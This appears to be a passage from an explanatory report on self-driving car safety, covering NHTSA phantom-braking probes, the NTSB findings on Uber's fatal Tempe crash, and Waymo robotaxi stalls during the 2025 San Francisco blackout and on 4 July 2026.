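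A third option is to limit how hard or how long the car may brake on its own, so that the driver behind loses less of the gap, as the table above shows. But a car that may brake at only 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 16, and would hit an obstacle 16 metres away at about 35 km/h. Such limits suit a driver-assistance system better than a robotaxi, because a driver can brake harder. A car can also combine the remedies by braking gently at first and harder once it has confirmed the threat, so that the driver behind sees the brake lights earlier.

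### What the investigations found

NHTSA has investigated unneeded braking in both assisted and driverless cars, and several of its cases have ended since 2024. It opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022. The opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints and no crashes. The complaints concerned cars using adaptive cruise control and Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance features, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. All of these features are separate from emergency braking.

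NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without action by Tesla. By then, it covered 695,000 cars and, with duplicates removed, 25,900 reports. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed with nothing ahead, often on sunny days with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions and cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but noted that it had not found the cars free of a safety defect.

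The lack of collisions is consistent with a simple calculation. If a car loses 20 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres. At 65 mph, a driver one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres. Only a driver following much more closely or reacting much more slowly would hit the car.

Tesla dropped radar from these cars in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the complaint data matched that change. This suggests that a second sensor is useful, but it doesn't prove that removing the radar caused the braking. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reports to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The decline probably overstates the improvement, because NHTSA saw complaints rise and fall with recalls and press coverage.

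The Honda cases involve automatic emergency braking. NHTSA counted 1,294 consumer complaints about CR-V and Accord cars from model years 2017 to 2022. Those complaints and Honda's own reports included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limits, but many complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of the Insight and Passport. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives figures of 295,125 cars, 475 reports and three alleged crashes for that investigation. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a page on the consumer site CarComplaints, still listed the case as pending in December 2025, with no recall.

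Owners of CR-Vs and Accords sued Honda in 2018, and a jury eventually found for the company. Honda argued that the braking system was imperfect but not defective, Carscoops reported. ISO 21448 also allows for some mistakes by a braking system but calls for the developer to set a limit on them.

On 24 July 2026, Honda told its dealers to update the software in certain Accords and CR-Vs because "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" (*Product Update*, 2026). A week later, Honda replaced the bulletin with one that doesn't mention unexpected deceleration and describes the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the car slows down. Honda labelled both versions a product update, not a recall.

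NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. According to Cruise's recall filing, the car in each case had braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

NHTSA reviewed 7,632 reports of hard braking and found 10 crashes with four injuries, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. It found no crashes from cars that had stopped inappropriately, but NHTSA judged that the risk from a stalled car depends heavily on its location and visibility, according to GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024). In August 2024 Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its robotaxis for a software update, which ended the investigation. Silicon Republic's *Cruise recalls nearly 1,200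 robotaxis to resolve US probe* reported that the company disagreed that a recall was necessary but made one to settle the matter.

Ten crashes in 7,632 hard brakings is about one in 760, well below the one in a hundred in the invented example. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the Cruise reports may include justified braking. Cruise also drove on city streets, where speeds and headways differ from those on motorways.

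NHTSA opened a similar investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that motorcyclists had run into two Toyota Highlanders fitted with Zoox's system after the cars braked unexpectedly, and that both riders had minor injuries. NHTSA had four crashes on file by the time it closed the case on 31 March 2025.

Zoox had recalled the software that month. Its filing, quoted in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), described two situations. In the first, the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near a crossing, and the software "may have reacted overcautiously". In the second, a motorcyclist was approaching quickly from behind. All 258 vehicles had received the fix by November 2024, according to The Brake Report's *Zoox Recalls ADS Software for Braking Issue*,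 so Zoox had finished the repair before the recall.

The cars in the second situation were reacting to real motorcyclists but probably mispredicted where they were going. Cruise's recall likewise concerned wrong predictions of where others would move. A second sensor that confirms a motorcycle's presence would do little to prevent this kind of false alarm. These crashes also undermine the assumption that chance determines whether anyone is behind the car when it brakes, because if a motorcycle approaching fast from behind triggers the braking, someone is always there.

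Zoox's next recall, in May 2025, concerned the opposite error. It covered 270 driverless vehicles and came after one of them and a passenger car crashed in Las Vegas. Shepardson (2025) reported that the software could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped, and that the Zoox vehicle might then be unable to avoid it.

### Crashes from behind

The Cruise and Zoox figures can't show what share of all robotaxi crashes involve another vehicle hitting the robotaxi from behind. NHTSA was investigating braking, so its Cruise count leaves out cases such as a distracted driver rolling into a robotaxi at a red light.

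Even if a robotaxi is hit from behind in a high share of its crashes, that is weak evidence that its braking was to blame. Suppose human-driven cars have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in two of them. If a robotaxi avoids six of the other eight, it has four crashes and is hit from behind in two. The share rises from 20% to 50%, although other drivers hit the robotaxi from behind no more often than they hit human-driven cars. A better test would be to compare the rate of these crashes per mile with that of human drivers on the same streets, and to check the robotaxi's recorded speed in the seconds before each impact.

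Those records can still leave the cause of a crash unclear. In Cruise's three original crashes, the other road user was already closing in when the robotaxi braked. Some of these collisions might have happened anyway, but the braking gave the other person less time to avoid the robotaxi.

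## What happened when Uber's test car was set to hold back its braking?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system (ADS) hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but held back its braking for the next second. Uber's engineers had set it to do this because they were worried about false alarms.

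The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit street with a 45 mph limit. The ADS had been driving for 19 minutes, and one Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Herzberg, 49, was walking across the street from the central reservation, away from any pedestrian crossing. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

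| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The software now classifies her as an unknown object that is standing still. |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | She becomes a vehicle that is standing still. |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | She is still a vehicle, but the software now expects it to travel along the next lane. |
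| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | She becomes a bicycle that is standing still. |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | The software expects the bicycle to travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She becomes an unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans a path around her to the right. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | She becomes a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software starts to suppress braking. |
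| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends. An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS. |
| 0 | 39 | Impact. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before it hit Herzberg, but mainly for a right turn at the next junction.

The weakness was in how the software predicted where things would go; no sensor failed. The software combined an object's past positions with a goal based on the object's type. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions and treated it as new.

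Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crossing only by measuring their movement while continuing to classify them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition, a person crossing between junctions, was ordinary. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way.

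### Why the software waited

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical papers behind the final report, the software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The second figure is a limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

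In an emergency the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. If the hazard remained, there were two possibilities:

- If braking within the limits would avoid the collision, the car braked up to those limits.
- If it would not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

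Uber told the NTSB it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres, and it had some reason to worry about the traffic behind. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records don't show how many of those followed unneeded braking.

Press reports also gave a commercial motive for holding back the braking. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relays an explanation from Ars Technica that unneeded braking makes rides less comfortable, and that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. This account is second-hand. Comfort would have mattered for the planned service, but Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017,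 and there were none in the car that night.

### What the design asked of the operator

The operator was the fallback for every hazard that the ADS would not handle. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, operators had to watch the road, keep their hands and feet hovering over the wheel and brake, and be ready to intervene at any time. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to log the system's mistakes. After fitting a tablet that made the logging simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person.

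The suppression rules relied on the operator to notice an emergency without help, since the car gave no warning when the one-second delay began. An attentive operator would probably have been braking already, and one who had looked away could do little in a second.

The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds.

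The operator had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB uses the term "automation complacency" for the resulting loss of attention, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

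An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) away when it came out of the bend before the crash site, and the NTSB estimated that the driver would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate looks conservative, because full braking from 44 mph takes about 21 metres. Based on distance alone, the driver could have waited more than 2.5 seconds.

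### Volvo's brakes

The SUV left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands from the two systems.

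Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 cases, braking delayed the car enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

These are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and they assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly.

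### Would braking at once have saved her?

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* points out that when action suppression began, the car could still have braked hard to soften its impact with Herzberg. It also reports that the car alerted the operator at that moment, but the NTSB found that the alert came a second later.

If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown, because the collision was already unavoidable within the braking limits. The operator would have heard the alert 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2, which is still very little time for somebody looking at a phone. Under the software's rules that night, the delay by itself made little difference. The braking limits and the rule against braking merely to reduce the impact mattered more.

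The recorded speeds allow an estimate of what stronger braking would have done. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, about 22 metres from the point of collision. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

| Braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
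| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits that night) | 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (the jerk limit Uber adopted later) | 22 mph |
| Up to 9 m/s², after a lag of 0.2 seconds | 13 mph |
| 9 m/s² instantly | The car stops 1 to 2 metres short |

The last row is for a car with perfect brakes. Real brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so the car would probably still have reached her path. The result also depends on the 22-metre figure, which could be off by a metre or two, enough to turn a near miss into a slow collision.

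The jerk limit has a large effect because, at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the time that was left. Even so, an impact at 31 mph carries over a third less energy than one at 39 mph, and one at 22 mph carries about two-thirds less. Braking would also have delayed the car by a fraction of a second, and a delay of that kind let Herzberg get clear in most of Volvo's simulations. Immediate hard braking would therefore have given her a much better chance of surviving, but it is not certain that it would have saved her.

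Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. To stop within Uber's limits, the car needed to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, about one second before it recognised the emergency. If it had started four seconds before impact, it could have stopped with ordinary, even braking of about 2.6 m/s², well below the level that triggered suppression. Suppression took effect only because the software had spent more than four seconds failing to work out where she was going.

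### Who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which may have been influenced by drugs.

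The NTSB did not name action suppression in the probable cause, but it found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development if other safeguards exist. Uber had removed two of them, Volvo's automatic braking and the second employee.

*Death By Uber 4*, Green's human-factors critique, calls it inexplicable that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The objection has force, because the NTSB's own report says that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and Uber relied entirely on a person doing that to respond to emergencies. But this operator did more than lose focus during a long, dull shift. She had started a video before the car reached the public road, against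 company policy, and it was still playing when the car hit Herzberg.

Prosecutors also placed the responsibility on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

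### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Two trained employees rode in each car, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

The software changes addressed most of the failures in the timeline. The ADS now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions. Uber shortened the action suppression delay and then removed it, and let the car brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Uber solved the interference by moving its radars to another frequency, and engineers from both companies agreed which system would have priority over the brakes.

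Uber reran the crash data through its new software and told the NTSB that the software would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after it removed suppression. That result is encouraging, but it comes from low-speed driving on a short loop. A car braking at 7 m/s² can stop in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it has more time to confirm a hazard before it has to brake hard. Uber's figures can't show how many false alarms the same software would have produced at the speed of the Tempe crash.

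The NTSB also recommended that Uber finish introducing a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take four to five years. The agency's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired Uber's automated driving unit, and that the NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024.

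## Why did Waymo's robotaxis stall in the San Francisco blackout?

Uber's test car depended on the person behind the wheel in an emergency. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but at some dark traffic lights they needed confirmation from remote staff in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines. On the evening of 20 December 2025, those staff fell behind with the cars' requests.

### The day of the blackout

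A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of the city. At one point 130,000 customers were without power, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Power cuts trap people in lifts and set off building alarms. The fire department received 801 calls for service in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507.

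Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission give the fullest account of what the robotaxis did. Waymo answered the regulator's questions on 30 January 2026, using logs from its cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) followed two weeks later. The agency (SFMTA) runs the city's streets and its public transport network, Muni, and also wrote for the police, fire and emergency management departments. The agency's figures come from dispatch records and calls from the public, which the city keeps to run its services rather than to count robotaxi problems.

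| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already out. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters stop to move it so that more units can get in. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back to its depot because some of its own buildings have lost power. City dispatchers begin ringing Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. |
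| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their normal level, and staff take longer to answer. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:32 | Firefighters go to a building fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car blocks the avenue in front of one of the units. |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher who rang about the car on Grant Avenue is still on hold. |
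| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

Bloomberg described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

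### What Waymo's figures count

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only about half that many Waymos were in the area.

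Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended in retrieval. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. SFCTA reports a total of at least 63.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the cars were stopped. A car that blocked a bus for 40 minutes and then drove off counts as a success, as does one that waited for two minutes in an empty side street.

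Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every logged stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. So the cars could handle dark junctions, usually without a long wait. But a fleet of several hundred cars can still clog a district if a modest share of its crossings go wrong at the same time.

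### Where Waymo and the city differ

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The comparison is rough, because people are more likely to be stuck, and to complain, during a blackout. But SFMTA thinks its count is too low, because staff put running the service ahead of paperwork and reported more transit problems verbally than in writing.

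Waymo says it knows of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city has records of at least four. The city's figure is probably more accurate because it comes from the first responders who moved the cars. Waymo concedes in its filing that it can't speak for what first responders experienced.

The two accounts also differ on when the trouble started and ended. Waymo places the start at about 5 p.m., but by then firefighters had already moved a car at the substation and dispatchers had been calling the hotline for about two hours. Waymo's blog post says that pausing the service and telling cars to park kept them from adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery. The city's busiest two hours for reports came after that pause. A likely reason is that suspending rides stops new bookings but doesn't remove cars from the road. Cars that were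 waiting for an answer still had to wait, and others had to cross the same dark junctions to return to a depot.

Dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo through its hotline. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. But the blackout can't be the whole explanation, because during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls and got an effective response only after a text from the mayor.

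Stanford CIS, the law centre that had earlier criticised the definition of the minimal risk condition, argued in an essay that Waymo should disclose much more about the jams. Waymo volunteered its three main figures (the number of cars, the number of stops and the share that drove on), and SFMTA thanked it for them. But the city still can't see how long each stop lasted or where it happened, because Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed reports it sends to the state. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many of the 1,593 stops blocked a bus route or a fire station.

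### Why the requests piled up

Waymo introduced confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Its blog post says the company is now refining them "to match our current scale". The following example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the problem with scale by treating the requests as a queue.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blacked-out district. Each car reaches a dark signal every 2 minutes and sends a request at one signal in ten, so it sends a request every 20 minutes and the fleet sends 40 a minute. A staff member takes 30 seconds to answer each one, so twenty people can barely keep up.

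With only fifteen people, the team can answer 30 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 10 a minute at first. Growth slows as cars stop, because a stopped car doesn't reach any more signals. The queue levels off when 600 cars are moving and 200 are stopped, since the moving cars then send only 30 requests a minute. The team releases 30 cars a minute, so each car waits 200 / 30 minutes, or nearly 7 minutes.

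| Staff | Requests they can answer in a minute | Cars standing | Time each car stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | about 20 | 30 seconds |
| 15 | 30 | 200 | nearly 7 minutes |
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 600 | 1 hour |

Losing a quarter of the staff turns a half-minute pause into a wait of nearly seven minutes. On an ordinary day, though, the district needs far fewer than fifteen people. Suppose each of the 800 cars then sends a request every five hours, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or unmarked roadworks. The fleet sends fewer than three requests a minute, and a team of five could answer about 99 in 100 of them immediately. If the power failed, the same five people would leave 600 cars standing for an hour each, even though a manager who looked at a year of ordinary days would conclude that five were enough.

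The team of five is the right size only if the cars need help independently of one another. In a blackout, they all need help at the same time for the same reason, so the number of staff required can't be estimated from records of ordinary days.

The example leaves out several things that matter on a real street. A car stopped at a junction holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis, and the jam creates more situations in which cars need advice. But Waymo says its cars normally resolve most of their questions before a staff member answers. That probably helps when a car is waiting to see whether a van will pull out, but much less at a dark signal, because the signal looks the same a minute later.

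The queue shortens if cars send fewer requests, staff answer faster or fewer cars are on the road. In the example, fifteen staff would easily keep up if each car sent a request at one signal in twenty. They would also keep up if 200 of the cars had left the road before the queue formed. About 125 cars are standing after 20 minutes and about 190 after an hour, and by then it is too late to prevent the jam by taking cars out of service. Waymo suspended its service roughly 55 minutes after requests surged.

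Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars. Fewer of them may have been able to help at a dark signal, because Waymo lets its staff answer only the types of request they are certified for.

### Two other mass stalls

A group of robotaxis had stalled in San Francisco before. Late on 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach and blocked traffic for about 15 minutes. The day before, state regulators had voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. Cruise blamed a large music festival several miles away, which it said had strained the mobile network and delayed its contact with the cars.

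If that explanation is right, the company may have had enough staff but been unable to use them fully because poor connections slowed each exchange. In the invented example, if each exchange takes 45 seconds instead of 30, twenty people can do the work of only about thirteen.

The third mass stall happened on 4 July 2026, when a fireworks display on the Golden Gate Bridge drew more than 100,000 people to the northern waterfront. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded in the Presidio, the large park next to the bridge, while Waymo put the number at "several". More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In a later letter, the mayor wrote that automated cars had stopped in traffic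 lanes and that Muni shuttles were caught in the gridlock.

Many people in the area lost mobile phone service that night. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated cars, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote staff would be too few if 100 cars got stuck at once. Waymo said that some cars had run out of battery power while idling in the jam, NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that staff and firefighters took several hours to clear the cars.

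A stationary electric car still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If they draw 3 kilowatts and the car has 9 kilowatt-hours left, perhaps a tenth of a full charge, the battery will be flat in three hours. After that, remote advice is useless and somebody has to tow the car. A car low on charge should leave before the crowd does, so avoiding this depends as much on the fleet's plan for the evening as on the software in each car.

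At Lake and Arguello Streets, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one when they could have driven round it, according to a Chronicle report relayed in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Drivers further back slowly realised that the cars weren't going to move and overtook them one at a time. The president of the city's firefighters' union told KQED that he had seen this before, and that if the first car in a line can't work out what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights". Human drivers in a line usually differ enough that one soon pulls out, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same choice.

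Robotaxis didn't create the jam. Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit Behind the July 4th* (2026) reports that the northern waterfront has no rail line and hardly any high-capacity buses, and that Muni carried 41,000 more passengers than on the previous Fourth of July. Waymo told Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* that unplanned road closures had contributed too. This is a fair defence against the charge that Waymo ruined the evening, but it does less to excuse the cars' performance, because a jam after fireworks is easy to foresee and human drivers could at least steer round a stopped car.

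### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run automated cars or lorries. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the companies would disclose how often their staff help their vehicles.

Waymo was the only company with remote staff outside the United States. Half of its remote staff were in the Philippines, and they needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's staff could drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which goes beyond remote assistance. Signals took an average of about 100 milliseconds to travel between vehicle and staff at the fastest companies and 300 at the slowest.

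At the San Francisco hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, asked how Waymo could justify relying on staff in the Philippines during an emergency. A Waymo manager answered that their location had made no difference in the blackout. Waymo's figures on signal delay support him. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds each way for overseas staff and 150 for staff in the United States, and that extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with the backlog, which kept cars standing for minutes. These figures don't measure whether staff abroad give worse advice.

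Markey's office was also sceptical of the companies' assurance that their vehicles would reject bad advice. It cited an NTSB finding that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. Staff who hurry through a backlog of requests about junctions with dead traffic lights could likewise send a car into the path of a lorry.

The companies' letters are more useful than the report on what happens when a vehicle gets no reply. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that an Aurora lorry would then make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. In a letter in the same file, Zoox said that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are stretched. This is the "fewer cars" remedy from the queue example, and it works best before a queue has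 formed.

Waymo wrote that its cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. In the blackout, however, the problem was mostly that too few staff were available to answer the cars' requests, and according to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until staff deal with them. A car with a good connection and no answer could therefore block a junction for longer than one that had lost contact. A time limit on the wait would help, although a car already at the stop line might have to cross the dark junction to pull over.

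Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices, while accepting that remote staff aren't inherently unsafe and may be a useful backup. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would also introduce a bill setting standards for where the staff work, how quickly signals reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. A limit on signal delay would not have helped the cars in the blackout. Requiring companies to report how many requests cars make and how long they wait for answers would be more relevant.

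### Fixes, and the earthquake question

Waymo's fixes mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more context and can cross dark signals with less help. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so Waymo can react sooner. SFCTA lists further changes that Waymo described at the March hearing, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

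These fixes are sensible, and in the queue example halving the requests would clear the backlog. But the new setting applies only to blackouts, so it would have done little on 4 July, when the cars faced a traffic jam, a weak phone network and flat batteries.

Some of the city's questions are still open. KQED reported that at the March hearing, Sam Cooper, Waymo's programme manager for incident response, said the company took "full responsibility" for the communication gaps. But he couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, and he wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software. The city had sent two of those messages about the fire near Grant Avenue before a dispatcher phoned to have the Waymo there removed. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* reported a new inquiry after the fireworks.

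SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans as well as fixes. Each company would scale its plan to the size of its fleet, write it in consultation with the city, and test it with the city in tabletop exercises and, if necessary, on the road. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the industry, wrote to the state in July that companies should show they can cope with major events before they deploy. Waymo told the regulator in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. After the mayor's letter, it pointed to the basketball and World Cup matches that its service had handled well. Unlike the blackout, those matches were scheduled in advance, although the fireworks were too.

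San Francisco burned after the 1906 earthquake, and SFMTA expects that a major earthquake today could start fires through gas leaks and damage the routes that emergency vehicles and evacuees need. Power and mobile networks could fail together, and cars would then send more requests over worse connections to a remote team no bigger than before. Tow trucks would struggle to reach stopped cars, and Waymo's depots might lose power, as they did in December.

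A company can rehearse part of this without an earthquake by simulating several hundred cars reaching dark signals in one district, cutting the connection for some of them, and measuring the longest wait for an answer. The equivalent figure for 20 December would be a good starting point, but Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic.

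## What do stopped robotaxis cost police, fire and ambulance crews?

During the San Francisco blackout, a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. On ordinary days, an emergency crew usually encounters only one or two stopped robotaxis and loses a few minutes. Crews' reports describe these encounters in detail but are less reliable on how often they happen and what harm results.

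### The fire department's log

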